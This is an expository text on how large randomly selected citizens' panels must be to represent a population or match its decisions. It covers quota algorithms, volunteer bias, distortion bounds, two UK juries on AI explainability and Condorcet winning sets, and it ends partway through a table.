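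Organisers sometimes give small groups extra seats. Involve recommends this when a group would otherwise have only one member on the panel, so that one person does not have to speak for everyone like them. However, the extra seats give the group more than its share of the votes if the panel decides by majority.

The numbers get much larger when organisers want to represent combinations of traits. Spada imagines a population with five equal categories each for ethnicity, age, income and location, and two for gender. There are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 1,250 combinations, so a panel needs at least 1,250 members to include one person from each. This minimum assumes that organisers choose members to fill each combination. If they drew 1,250 people at random, about 37 per cent of the combinations would have nobody. If one ethnic minority makes up only a tenth of the population, Spada's minimum rises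 to 2,500. To estimate opinion within every combination, Spada multiplies the 2,500 by 370, roughly the sample needed for a 5-point margin of error in a population of 20,000, to get 925,000 people.

Nobody would convene such a panel, and few decisions require an opinion estimate for every combination of age, income and ethnicity. But the calculation is a good reason to doubt an organiser's claim that 70 people represent a country "in all its diversity".

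### Quotas and the price of equal chances

Organisers usually set quotas for one trait at a time rather than for combinations of traits, as Flanigan and Volić (2026) explain in *The New Mathematics of Democracy*. A small panel can meet these quotas, but a panel of 20 with ten women and ten people under 40 meets both even if all the women are over 40.

A gender quota stops the number of women from varying much by chance, but it does far less to reduce the sampling error in opinions. If 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men favour a release, fixing the number of women at 50 on a panel of 100 reduces the standard error for support from 5.0 points to 4.9. The reduction is larger if the trait used for the quota strongly predicts opinion. With 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men in favour, the standard error falls to 4.0 points.

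Quotas exist mainly to correct for who volunteers. Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia (2023), in *Mini-Public Selection*, imagine a climate assembly of 100 people drawn from 1,000 volunteers. In the population, 18 per cent are "not very concerned" about climate change, but only 5 per cent of the volunteers are. A simple lottery among the volunteers would seat about five unconcerned people. If the organisers require between 16 and 20, they have to give unconcerned volunteers a much better chance. Filling 18 seats from the 50 unconcerned volunteers gives each a 36 per cent chance, while each of the other 950 has a less than 9 per cent chance of getting one of the remaining 82 seats.

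Equal chances and proportional seats are therefore incompatible whenever the pool is skewed. Many political theorists would regret this, because they see equal chances as one of the main attractions of a lottery. Organisers can still make the chances as equal as the quotas allow, but this is hard to compute. There are more than 10 to the power 139 ways to pick 100 people from 1,000. When quotas overlap, even deciding whether any panel meets them all is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to work quickly for every pool.

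Older selection programs filled seats one at a time, each time choosing at random among people who seemed unlikely to cause trouble with the quotas later. They usually found a panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being on it. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues instead designed an algorithm, LEXIMIN, that makes the lowest chance in the pool as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It works as follows:

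1. Find some panels that meet the quotas.
2. Work out the fairest lottery over those panels. A volunteer's chance is the sum of the probabilities of all the panels that include them.
3. Search for another panel that would make the lottery fairer, add it, and repeat until no such panel exists.
4. Draw one panel from the final lottery.

The method is practical because a result in geometry, Carathéodory's theorem, guarantees that a lottery over relatively few panels can achieve the fairest chances.

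Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues tested LEXIMIN on data from ten real panels of 20 to 170 seats and compared it with LEGACY, the program the Sortition Foundation in Britain had used before. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, so their average chance of selection was 6.4 per cent. LEGACY gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent, while the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was 2.6 per cent. In the median case, LEGACY gave 46 per cent of volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN's minimum. The people with almost no chance under LEGACY tended to have several traits that were overrepresented in the pool. They would probably have had low chances in most other pools too, so LEGACY may have systematically excluded some kinds of people. LEXIMIN took from one second to 67 minutes to run on an ordinary laptop.

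LEXIMIN raises the chances of the volunteers least likely to be selected, but it can give others a chance close to 100 per cent. This gives volunteers an incentive to lie, since organisers can't check whether somebody really is unconcerned about climate change. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) therefore treats a lottery as more equal only if the lowest chance is higher and the highest chance is lower. It also deals with members who drop out after the draw and may leave a quota unfilled. Flanigan and Volić describe another approach, which selects replacements together with the panel, using simulated dropouts.

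de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, criticise equal-chance algorithms such as LEXIMIN for a different reason. Because the final lottery contains only a few panels, some volunteers may almost always appear together and others never. Their alternative gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. An organiser could in principle do this by drawing names from a hat, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel fits, but it would take far too long. Their algorithm gets the same result much faster, and worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. It tended to produce panels with more varied combinations of traits. When de Azevedo and Gölz removed one set of quotas, such as those for age, its panels were also more likely to meet them by luck. But individual chances were less equal than under LEXIMIN and similar algorithms, so organisers still have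 to decide which they care about more.

These algorithms are widely used. Flanigan and Volić report that organisers used Panelot, a free website that hosts several of them, to draw 1,071 assemblies in 2024 and 2025.

The public also has to believe that the draw was honest. Between 2017 and 2018 an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections, and opponents of the assembly's recommendations used this to question whether it was biased. For a panel in Michigan, organisers converted LEXIMIN's lottery into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Volunteers could check their own chances by looking up how many of the 1,000 panels included them.

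### What quotas cannot correct

A panel can match the census on age, gender and education and still be unrepresentative in its views. Suppose that half the population is worried about AI, and that 6 per cent of the worried people accept an invitation but only 2 per cent of the others do. The overall response rate is then 4 per cent, which is within the typical range, and three-quarters of the volunteers are worried. If the same gap exists in every age group and at every level of education, quotas for age and education will not correct it, and a panel of 100 will have about 75 worried members instead of 50.

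Adding members does not help either. A panel of 1,000 from the same pool will have about 750 worried members. Its standard error is only 1.4 points, but its share of worried members is off by 25 points because of who volunteered. Large self-selected panels can therefore look much more reliable than they are.

Organisers can correct the bias with a quota for the attitude itself. The organisers of the Brexit assembly chose members so that 52 per cent had voted to leave the European Union and 48 per cent to remain, as in the referendum. This worked because the referendum result was public. Involve notes that attitude quotas require reliable figures from an election or a good survey. Such figures may not exist for a question about a new AI model, and the answers people give before learning about the model may not be the ones that matter.

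Organisers also cannot set quotas for everything. *Mini-Public Selection* points out that a simple lottery of the whole population would represent even groups that nobody thought to measure. If 17 per cent of people have had their identity stolen, about 17 of 100 members would be victims. A lottery no longer guarantees this once people can decline. A good selection algorithm may recover the right share if identity theft has no effect on volunteering among people who are alike on the quota traits. If victims are keener to join a panel on AI fraud than other people of the same age and education, the panel will have too many of them, and the organisers may never find out.

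An open invitation is still not necessarily better, because an organised campaign can dominate it. Spada recalls an online town hall at which President Obama let the public submit questions and vote on them. People posted more than 92,000 questions and cast about 3.6 million votes. Seven of the ten most popular questions on the budget were about legalising marijuana, after a campaign by a group that favoured it. A lottery makes it much harder for a campaign to dominate a panel, because its supporters cannot choose to be invited. Spada considers this a better argument for sortition than the claim that small panels are statistically representative.

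### Measuring how closely a panel resembles the population

A panel either meets the quota for a trait or misses it. Brustle and colleagues propose a measure that also works for traits that come in degrees, such as how worried somebody is about AI on a scale from 0 to 1. They use the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. If the panel's answers are piles of earth along the scale, the distance is the least work needed to rearrange them to match the population's answers, where work is the share of earth moved multiplied by how far it moves.

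Suppose half the population is at 0.2 on the scale and half at 0.8. A panel of four has one member at 0.2 and three at 0.8. To match the population, a quarter of the panel has to move by 0.6, so the distance is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Another panel has all four members at 0.5. Its average equals the population's, but every member has to move by 0.3, so the distance is 0.3. The larger distance reflects how poorly this panel of moderates resembles a divided public, which a comparison of averages would miss.

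Brustle and colleagues call a panel ε-representative for a trait if this distance is at most ε (epsilon). The panel's average is then also within ε of the population's. They prove that a random panel is ε-representative for ℓ traits at once, with probability at least 1-δ, if its size is

k = O((1/ε²) × (log ℓ + log(1/δ))).

The formula again doesn't include the population's size. Halving ε quadruples the number of members needed, as with the standard error, but adding traits raises it only slightly because ℓ appears only inside a logarithm. This is consistent with Spada's 1,250 combinations because ε is an absolute tolerance. A panel with no members from a 5 per cent minority is only 0.05 away from the population on that trait, well within an ε of 0.1.

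The O in the formula omits a large constant. One step of the proof requires k to be at least (16/ε²) × ln(ℓ/δ). With ε at 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk of failure, that is about 4,800 members for one trait and 8,500 for ten. Panels of this size are large enough for any trait on the scale, but usually far larger than necessary. For a yes-or-no trait, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the panel's share and the population's. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on random samples, guarantees the same accuracy with 185 members for one such trait and 300 for ten. The standard error suggests that about 100 are enough for one.

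Brustle and colleagues assume that organisers draw members uniformly from the whole population and that everyone serves. They leave the study of panels with quotas to future work. A panel drawn at random from the pool of mostly worried volunteers would stay about 0.25 away from the population on that trait, however many members it had.

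## How large a panel must be for its decision to match the public's

A panel can differ from the population and still reach the same decision. When members vote between two options, an unlucky draw changes the result only if it gives most of the seats to supporters of the option the public would reject.

In the release example, the population prefers release to vetted users (B) over general release (A) by 55 to 45. Suppose organisers draw five people at random, and all five serve and vote for the option they prefer. A wins if at least three of them prefer it. The chance of this is 10 × 0.45³ × 0.55² + 5 × 0.45⁴ × 0.55 + 0.45⁵, or about 41 per cent, so a panel of five is not much better than a coin toss. The table gives the chance that the less popular option wins for other panel sizes and splits.

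| Split in the population | 5 members | 21 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 48% | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| 55 to 45 | 41% | 32% | 16% | under 0.1% |
| 60 to 40 | 32% | 17% | 2% | practically zero |
| 80 to 20 | 6% | 0.1% | practically zero | practically zero |

To keep the chance of disagreeing with the public's majority below 5 per cent, a panel needs about seven members if the public is split 80 to 20, 65 if it is split 60 to 40, 270 at 55 to 45 and 6,800 at 51 to 49. When the public is closely divided, halving the winner's lead roughly quadruples the number of members needed.

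Organisers rarely know in advance how the public is split, so they can't choose the right panel size for each question, but they can still interpret the result carefully. An 11 to 10 vote on a panel of 21 provides almost no evidence about which side the public would take.

### Counting the cost of a wrong decision

The chance of a wrong result does not reflect how serious the mistake is. Choosing an option that 45 per cent of people want is a much smaller mistake than choosing one that only 20 per cent want. Researchers in social choice theory therefore measure how much worse off the panel's decision leaves the population.

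Suppose each person's dissatisfaction is 0 if they get their preferred option and 1 if they don't. If 55 of 100 people prefer B and 45 prefer A, total dissatisfaction is 45 under B and 55 under A. The distortion of a decision is its total dissatisfaction divided by that of the best option, so choosing A has a distortion of 55/45, or about 1.22. If the public were split 80 to 20, choosing the less popular option would have a distortion of 4.

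A random panel of five makes the wrong choice far more often when the public is split 55 to 45 than when it is split 80 to 20, but its expected distortion is lower, at 1.09 compared with 1.17. With 21 members, expected distortion is higher for the 55 to 45 split, at 1.07 compared with 1.003, because a panel of that size almost never makes the wrong choice when the split is 80 to 20. A panel therefore needs to be large to pick the winner on a close question, but a much smaller one may be enough to avoid serious harm.

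Metric distortion extends this to any degree of mismatch between a person and an option. It treats people and options as points in a space, and the distance from a person to an option measures how badly the option suits them. Distances must obey the triangle inequality, which means the direct route between two points is never longer than a route through a third.

*Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) gives an example with ten people and three options. The total distances from the ten people to the options are 101, 39 and 49, so the second option is best. A panel of the first two people would choose the first option, because it is closest to them, and the distortion would be 101/39, or about 2.59. Of the 45 possible pairs, 17 choose the first option, 18 the second and ten the third (ties go to the first). If organisers draw a pair at random, the expected total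 distance is (17/45) × 101 + (18/45) × 39 + (10/45) × 49 = 64.6, and the expected distortion is about 1.66.

The option with the lowest average distance from people's preferences is not always the one a majority prefers. Suppose that 55 per cent of people slightly prefer B, at a distance of 0.45 from B and 0.55 from A, while the other 45 per cent are at 0 from A and 1 from B. B wins the vote, but its average distance is 0.70 and A's is 0.30. A panel with low distortion would choose A. People have long disagreed about whether it should, because they disagree about how much the strength of a preference ought to count. Caragiannis and colleagues leave the use of the majority's choice as a standard to future work.

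### Hand-picked panels and random ones

Organisers may know how far apart people are but not which options the panel will face. They could use a fixed rule that always selects the same k people out of n. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that any such rule has a distortion of at least 5 - 12k/(n+2k), minus an arbitrarily small amount, on some question with two options. For a panel of four in a population of 1,000, this lower bound is about 4.95.

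In the constructed example, everyone is at distance 2 from everyone else, so no one is a natural stand-in for anyone else. One option is at distance 1 from each person outside the panel and 3 from each panel member. The other is just under 5 from each outsider and just under 3 from each member. The panel chooses the second option because it is slightly closer to its members, even though it is almost five times as far from the outsiders as the first. A badly chosen panel can produce a ratio far higher than five.

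A lottery has a better guarantee. If everyone has the same chance of a seat, the expected distortion is at most 3 - 2k/n, even for a panel of one. The proof has three steps:

1. The panel likes its own choice at least as much as the public's best option. By the triangle inequality, the distance between these two options is then at most twice the members' average distance from the public's best option.
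2. An outsider's cost is at most their distance from the public's best option plus the distance between the two options.
3. Because everyone is equally likely to be a member, the members' average distance from the public's best option is, in expectation, the same as the population's.

The cost to people outside the panel is, on average, at most three times the best possible cost. Panel members do better, which accounts for the small reduction of 2k/n. A fixed rule would have to seat a quarter of the population before its lower bound fell to 3, which is roughly the guarantee from drawing one person by lot.

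These results compare worst cases. For the fixed panel, the worst case is a question that somebody could have written after seeing who the members were, whereas with a lottery they would have to write it before the draw. The lottery's advantage here is that nobody can predict its result, which matters if a company or a government can influence what the panel is asked.

On an ordinary question, a hand-picked panel may easily do better than a random one. The panel of 20 that mirrors the three blocs, with 5, 11 and 4 members, always prefers B to A. A random panel of 20 prefers A about 25 per cent of the time and ties another 16 per cent of the time. But organisers could not deliberately pick the mirrored panel, because they don't know the blocs' sizes in advance.

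### How the size grows with the number of options

The bound of 3 - 2k/n hardly improves as a panel grows, unless the panel is a large part of the population. Caragiannis and colleagues show that no selection method can do better if the number of options is unlimited. In their example, one option suits everybody fairly well, and every possible panel also has an option tailored to it. Panels of four from only 20 people would require 4,845 tailored options. Whichever panel the organisers draw, its members find an option that suits them slightly better and everyone else much worse.

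Real menus are shorter. For m options, Caragiannis and colleagues prove that a random panel has an expected distortion of at most 1+ε if its size is

k = O((1/ε²) × ln(m/ε)).

With ε at 0.1, the panel's decision is at most 10 per cent worse for the public than the best one, on average. The panel can prefer a much worse option only if the draw is unlucky, and the chance of this shrinks exponentially as the panel grows. Having more options makes such an error more likely, but because the chance shrinks so fast, a few extra members make up for many extra options. As with the standard error, the population's size doesn't matter.

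The O again leaves out a constant, but the proof contains explicit numbers. For errors of this size, it is enough for k to be (25/(2ε²)) × ln(144m/ε), rounded up to a multiple of three, or larger. With the three options of the release example, that is about 340 people for ε = 0.5, 2,400 for ε = 0.2 and 10,500 for ε = 0.1. Under this formula, halving the error takes slightly more than four times as many members. Going from three options to 300 at ε = 0.1 raises the number only to about 16,200.

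A panel of 10,500 members is enough for any arrangement of people and options, but the proof gives a loose bound, and an organiser may need far fewer. The panel of five in the 55 to 45 vote had an expected distortion of 1.09, which is already below 1.1.

Caragiannis and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that the growth in their formula is about right. But the two bounds leave the required panel size very uncertain. With an ε of 1/30 and about ten million options, 50 members are too few to guarantee the result for every population, and about 276,000 are enough.

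Tests on survey data suggest that small panels often do much better than the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues drew panels of up to 40 from 2,498 Austrians in the European Social Survey and from 32,561 people in a 1994 American survey. Average distortion fell quickly towards 1 as panels grew, and fell faster in the Austrian data, where there were fewer options. But the researchers measured the distance between people by characteristics such as sex, race, marital status and education, weighted at random, and the options were the people in the survey. The test therefore shows that a small panel's most typical member is close to the population's most typical member. It is weaker evidence about a decision on AI, since two people with the same job and education may disagree completely about a release.

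### Preventing a disastrous draw

Expected distortion is an average over all the panels that organisers might draw, but the public gets the decision of only one. Suppose 95 out of 100 people want B and five want A, and each person's dissatisfaction is 0 with the option they want and 1 with the other. A random panel of five has about a one in 1,700 chance of including at least three of the people who want A. It would then choose A, which causes 19 times as much total dissatisfaction as B. If only one person in every thousand wanted A, the ratio would be 999, and it can rise without limit as the population grows.

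An algorithm called Fair Greedy Capture, designed by Soroush Ebadian and Evi Micha, can rule this out. It uses the distances between people:

1. Imagine a circle around every person, with all the circles growing at the same rate.
2. As soon as a circle contains n/k people (rounded up), pick one of them at random for the panel and set the others aside.
3. Continue with the people who are left. If seats remain empty at the end, fill them by lottery so that everyone's overall chance is still k/n.

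In the example, n/k is 20. The people who want B are all in the same place, so each of the first four circles captures 20 of them, and only the last seat can go to somebody who wants A. B therefore wins by at least four votes to one, whatever the draw.

Caragiannis and colleagues prove that with three or more members, no panel from Fair Greedy Capture can have a distortion above 127. This guarantee is very weak, but it doesn't get worse as the population grows. The best known lower bound is 5, so the true worst case may be much better. The algorithm can also bring expected distortion down to 1+ε, although the proof requires a panel of order (1/ε³) × ln(m/ε), which is larger than the proof for a simple lottery requires. In the survey tests, the algorithm did better than the simple lottery on average and produced fewer extreme results.

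Giving everyone an equal chance of a seat is not enough to make a panel's decision match the public's, because the decision also depends on which people serve together. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example in which half the population is in one place and half in another, and the organisers toss a coin to decide which half will be the panel. Everybody has a 50 per cent chance of a seat, and the panel includes half the population, but the expected distortion can be almost 2. The equal-chance algorithms that de Azevedo and Gölz criticise can have a milder version of this problem.

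Fair Greedy Capture is also limited in practice because organisers must know people's opinions. They usually know volunteers' age and postcode, which may be a poor substitute. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) simulated panels of 20 to 80 members and compared their concerns with the public's. Compared with a uniform draw, demographic quotas sometimes improved the match and sometimes worsened it, even with added quotas for party support. Quotas on the concerns themselves gave a better average match in every case where such panels were possible.

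A simple lottery needs no information about anyone, and larger panels make disasters unlikely even if they cannot rule them out. Brustle and colleagues calculate how many members this takes. Let D be the average person's distance from the public's best option. With probability at least 1-δ, the panel's choice is within T × D of the best option if the panel has

k = 2 × ln(1/δ) / ln(T²/(4(T-1)))

members, for any T above 2. This formula has no hidden constant, so it does give a head count. For 95 per cent confidence, it takes 51 members for T = 3, 21 for T = 4 and six for T = 10. The number of options makes no difference.

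The guarantee is loose. If the panel's choice is 4D away from the best option, the public's average distance from it can be up to five times as large as from the best option, because each person may be up to 4D farther away. No panel size can bring T down to 2 in every case. For example, when the public is almost evenly divided between two places, the average distance from the better place is about half the distance between them, so a panel that narrowly picks the wrong place is about 2D off.

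### Budgets and sliding scales

Many decisions are not a choice from a short list. A panel might divide a research fund between several projects, and there are infinitely many ways to do that. Brustle and colleagues study this case on the assumption that each person's cost lies between 0 and 1 and changes only slightly when the allocation changes slightly. If m is now the number of projects, a random panel comes within ε of the lowest possible average cost, in expectation, with a size of

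k = O((1/ε²) × m × ln(1/ε)).

Here the panel size is proportional to the number of projects, m, rather than to its logarithm. If each project can receive one of ten amounts, there are up to 10^m possible allocations, and the logarithm of 10^m is proportional to m. Brustle and colleagues also prove that any decision method needs a panel of at least the order of m/ε² members, so no method could work with a much smaller panel.

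The error ε is an amount added to the cost, not a percentage of it. If the best allocation has an average cost of 0.2, the panel's allocation has an average cost of at most 0.2+ε. For budgets, a percentage guarantee is impossible however large the panel is. Roughly, this is because the best allocation can have a cost of zero, and any percentage of zero is zero, so even a tiny mistake would break the guarantee.

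A budget can be efficient and still leave a minority with nothing, so Brustle and colleagues also consider a fairness condition called the core. A budget is in the core if no group could take its proportional share of the money and spend it in a way that every member would prefer. For example, a quarter of the population could object if all of them would prefer something that a quarter of the budget could buy. If a panel of nearly the same size as before chooses a budget that satisfies this condition among its own members, that budget very probably comes within ε of satisfying it for the whole population.

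The same pattern holds when a decision has several adjustable settings. An AI company releasing a model to vetted users might have to decide how many users to admit, how long to wait before admitting more and how closely to monitor them. With t such settings, Brustle and colleagues' result requires a panel of order (1/ε²) × t × ln(1/ε) for an expected distortion of 1+ε. A panel that chooses three settings needs fewer members than one that chooses 30, all else being equal, so it might be sensible to split a complicated policy between panels, as long as the parts don't depend on each other.

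### Who writes the options, and when

All the results for random panels assume that the options don't depend on who is on the panel. This assumption can fail, because citizens' assemblies often write their own recommendations and an organiser may narrow the choices after meeting the members. Even when a panel is drawn at random, someone who knows its members can write options that exploit their peculiarities. Organisers can ensure that the results still apply by publishing the options before the draw, but the members then can't propose a better one, and letting them do so is one of the main reasons to have people deliberate.

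With a standing panel, an unlucky draw also affects every decision the panel makes on related questions. The expectation is an average over draws, so organisers who drew a new panel for each question would get some unlucky draws and some lucky ones. If they keep one panel for three years, they have only one draw for all those questions.

### Whether members find their own best option

Most of the theorems also assume that the panel finds the option with the lowest total cost to its own members. Brustle and colleagues doubt this, because members may run out of time or misrepresent what they want. Their budget theorem allows for a panel that misses the best option. If the panel's allocation costs its members 20 per cent more than the best one, the same 20 per cent excess carries over to the public, plus the sampling error ε. Adding members reduces ε but not the 20 per cent excess.

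Voting alone often cannot find the best option, because a ranking does not show how strongly a person feels. Suppose options a and b are a distance of 1 apart. Half the voters are exactly at a, and the other half are midway between a and b but lean very slightly towards b, so the vote is a tie. The average distance from voters is 0.25 for a and 0.75 for b. A voting rule that breaks the tie in favour of b therefore picks an option three times as far from voters on average as the best one, which is a distortion of 3. Tossing a coin lowers the expected distortion to 2.

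No deterministic rule based only on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 3, even if the whole population votes. Randomized rules can do better, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) lowers their guarantee to 2.1441, close to the known limit of 2.11. A panel that only ranks options therefore cannot guarantee a distortion near 1, however large it is, although the formulas for k might suggest otherwise.

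Discussion can help because members can show how much they care. In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) model many small groups, drawn at random, that each compare two options. The option that wins the most head-to-head comparisons wins overall. If each group picks the option with the lower total cost to its members, groups of three are enough to bring the distortion down to 2.78. In another model, a group picks an option with a probability that depends on how strongly its members feel, and groups of four achieve 1.91. Groups of two do worse in the first model, where the usual way of choosing a winner from the comparisons can have a distortion of up to 4.41.

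The number of groups needed depends on the number of options, but the size of each group does not. Keeping the error small still takes many groups, so the method needs many people even though each group is small. Goel and colleagues argue that small groups are also more realistic. They cite Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people began to conform to a majority in groups of around five, and research that found less candid conversation in groups of more than eight. They conclude that a large group is unlikely to find its own best option through discussion.

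Influence between members also makes a panel less informative than the same number of independent people. If one persuasive member wins over half the room, the votes are no longer independent evidence of the public's view. Statisticians correct for this in clustered samples by dividing the sample size, k, by 1+(k-1)r, where r is the correlation between two members' votes. With a correlation of only 0.05, a panel of 100 is as informative as about 17 independent people, and the chance of the wrong result in the 55 to 45 vote rises from about 16 per cent to about a third. At that correlation, a single panel can't be more informative than 20 independent people, whatever its size, but several panels together can be if they don't influence each other.

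This assumes that the influence is arbitrary. Members may also change their minds together because they heard a good argument that would persuade most of the public too. The correlation is then not a problem, because the panel moves closer to the public's considered view.

### Biased pools and false answers

The theorems assume that everyone who is drawn agrees to serve. When the public is closely divided, even a small difference in acceptance rates can reverse the majority. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people who prefer A accept an invitation, and 4 per cent of those who prefer B do. Both rates are within the usual range, but the volunteers from whom the panel will be drawn prefer A by 50.6 to 49.4, although most of the public prefers B.

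Adding members does not correct a biased pool of volunteers, and it makes the wrong result more likely if the bias gives the minority view a majority in the pool. If about 45 per cent of the public supports option A, but A's supporters are twice as likely as others to accept an invitation, they make up 62 per cent of the volunteers. A random panel of five from this pool chooses A about 72 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 99 per cent of the time.

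Politics is a likely source of such gaps. According to *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026), citizens' assemblies have not often selected members by political views, which has led to political imbalance. The organisers of that project's panel included political views and concern about climate change in their selection criteria. Because the panel was long-term, they had to replace seven members as people's circumstances changed. They used market research methods to find newcomers with the missing traits, so the later panel was no longer chosen purely by lottery, even among volunteers.

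Brustle and colleagues do not cover panels with quotas, so the panel sizes in their theorems do not strictly apply to most panels that organisers convene.

Fair Greedy Capture gives people the same incentive to lie as quotas do, and it protects against unlucky draws only if the information about people's views is accurate. A simple lottery avoids this problem because it selects people without questioning them, but they can still exaggerate once they are on the panel. If the panel gives more weight to strong feelings, someone who mildly prefers general release has a reason to claim that the alternative would be a catastrophe.

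### Giving two juries the same question

Running the same process with two different panels can show how much a decision depends on who is on the panel. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two British citizens' juries held in February 2019, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. Each jury had 18 members, and nobody sat on both. They met for five days, with the same facilitators, materials and expert presentations. The Manchester jury met a week after the Coventry jury, according to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped to design and run them.

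The jurors had to decide whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this makes it less accurate. They compared three systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could explain its decisions fully, system B matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and system C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. The jurors voted anonymously on which system to use in four situations. These are the votes of both juries together:

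| Situation | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting employees | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

van der Veer and colleagues describe the two juries' votes as comparable in every situation except recruitment. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, six votes each. In Coventry 14 of the 18 chose system B, which leaves one vote for A and three for C. A decision-maker who had commissioned only the Coventry jury would have reported a clear public preference for system B, and one who had commissioned only the Manchester jury would have reported none.

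The difference between the juries could be due to chance, but a gap this large would be unlikely. If the 20 votes for B had been spread at random over the 36 jurors, a gap at least as large as 14 to six would occur about 2 per cent of the time. With four situations to compare, the chance of such a gap in at least one is about 7 per cent. The two cities may also have had different views of recruitment, or the discussions may have gone differently, but one pair of juries is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

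The result on the medical questions is what the calculations for lopsided votes would predict. If more than 80 per cent of informed people favour one option, two random panels of 18 will almost always agree on it. The criminal justice vote, however, was so close that A and B would have tied if one of the 36 jurors had switched from A to B. A panel of 18 seems large enough to find a strong consensus but too small to settle a close question, at least if all that matters is which option comes first.

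The two juries could also have agreed with each other without matching the public. The organisers advertised for jurors, mostly on a job website, and paid them £500 each. They chose 36 of the 451 applicants to match the census and a national survey of how comfortable people were with automated decisions. In both the survey and the juries, 64 per cent were uncomfortable. But if people who answer such adverts differ from others in a way the organisers didn't measure, both juries would have had the same bias.

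The juries also heard the same witnesses. In the medical situations, these included people close to those affected, such as a kidney patient waiting for a donor. In the other two, they were recruitment agency staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be judged by them. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected how jurors made the trade-off. Running more juries with the same witnesses would not reveal such an effect. To detect it, organisers would have to change the witnesses and keep the question the same.

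## Choosing a few representatives: what a small committee can guarantee

Nobody outside the Coventry and Manchester juries had any say in who sat on them. An organiser could instead ask the public whom they would trust with a decision, and give the k seats to the candidates who together have the best support. Because such a committee isn't drawn at random, it can be much smaller than a random panel and still come with a guarantee. But the guarantee covers only how voters feel about the members, not what the members decide.

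### Why one representative may not suffice

When every voter ranks all the candidates for a single seat, a Condorcet winner is the natural choice, but there may not be one. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with six voters and six candidates. The first voter ranks the candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the second ranks them 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 1, and each later voter's ranking moves the previous voter's top candidate to the bottom. Whoever gets the seat, five of the six voters prefer the same alternative. If candidate 3 gets it, for example, they prefer candidate 2. With 100 voters and 100 candidates in the same pattern, 99 voters would agree on a replacement.

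Two seats solve the problem in this example. If candidates 3 and 6 both get one, at most two of the six voters prefer any given outsider to both of them. Such a committee is called a Condorcet winning set, meaning that at most half of the voters prefer any given outsider to every member. Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine introduced the idea in 2011 and asked how many members are always enough to form such a set.

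Two members are not always enough, as a version of the same construction shows. Three parties, A, B and C, each put up five candidates. A third of the voters rank the parties A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Within each party, the voters' rankings of the five candidates form a cycle like the one above, so four-fifths of the voters prefer some other candidate from the same party to any given winner. If both seats go to party A, two-thirds of the voters prefer every party C candidate to both members. If A and B get one seat each, two-thirds of the voters rank party A above party B, and four-fifths of those prefer the same other A candidate to the A member. The committee therefore fails, because 53 per cent of all voters prefer that candidate to both members. Every other pair fails for one of these two reasons. A committee with one member from each party works, because at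 most 27 per cent of the voters prefer any one outsider to all three members.

### From a logarithm to five

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine also proved that with m candidates, log₂ m members (rounded up) are always enough. If every pair of candidates faces a vote, the average candidate wins half of their contests, so at least one candidate beats at least half of the others. That candidate takes a seat, everyone they beat drops out, and the process repeats with those who are left. Since the list at least halves each time, 1,000 candidates require at most 10 seats and a million at most 20.

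In 2020 Jiang, Munagala and Wang published a result on a related problem which implies that 32 members are enough for any election, however many candidates there are. Charikar and colleagues reduced this to six, and *A Few Good Choices* (Song, Nguyen and Lin, 2025) reduced it to five.

The short proof for five in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) starts with a lottery over the candidates. A voter's score for a candidate is the chance that the voter prefers this candidate to one drawn from the lottery. For example, if the lottery picks a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, a voter who ranks them in that order gives them scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.

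1. Choose a threshold t between 0 and 1. There is always some lottery for which no candidate gets a score above t from more than a share 1-t of the voters.
2. Draw k members from this lottery. A member "covers" a voter if the voter gives a score above t to everybody they like better than that member. Each draw covers a given voter with probability at least 1-t, so all k draws miss the voter with probability at most t^k. At least one possible committee must do as well as the average, and leaves at most a share t^k of the voters uncovered.
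3. Anyone who prefers an outsider to the whole committee is either uncovered or gives the outsider a score above t. Together these voters make up at most 1-t+t^k of the population.

With the best choice of t, this becomes 1 - (k-1)/k^(k/(k-1)). The result is about 46.5 per cent for five members, which is less than half, but 52.8 per cent for four, so the argument narrowly fails there.

The hard part is showing that the lottery in step 1 exists. Song and colleagues imagined a market in which voters with random incomes face personal prices for each candidate, and derived the lottery from the market's equilibrium. The 2026 version of the proof uses a fixed-point theorem directly.

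The table's middle column gives the proven upper limit on the share of voters who prefer any one outsider to every member of a well-chosen committee. The last column gives 2/(k+1). In the worst elections, whichever committee is chosen, the share who prefer some outsider to all its members can be arbitrarily close to this value.

| Members (k) | Proven limit | Worst known elections |
|---|---|---|
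| 2 | 75% | 67% |
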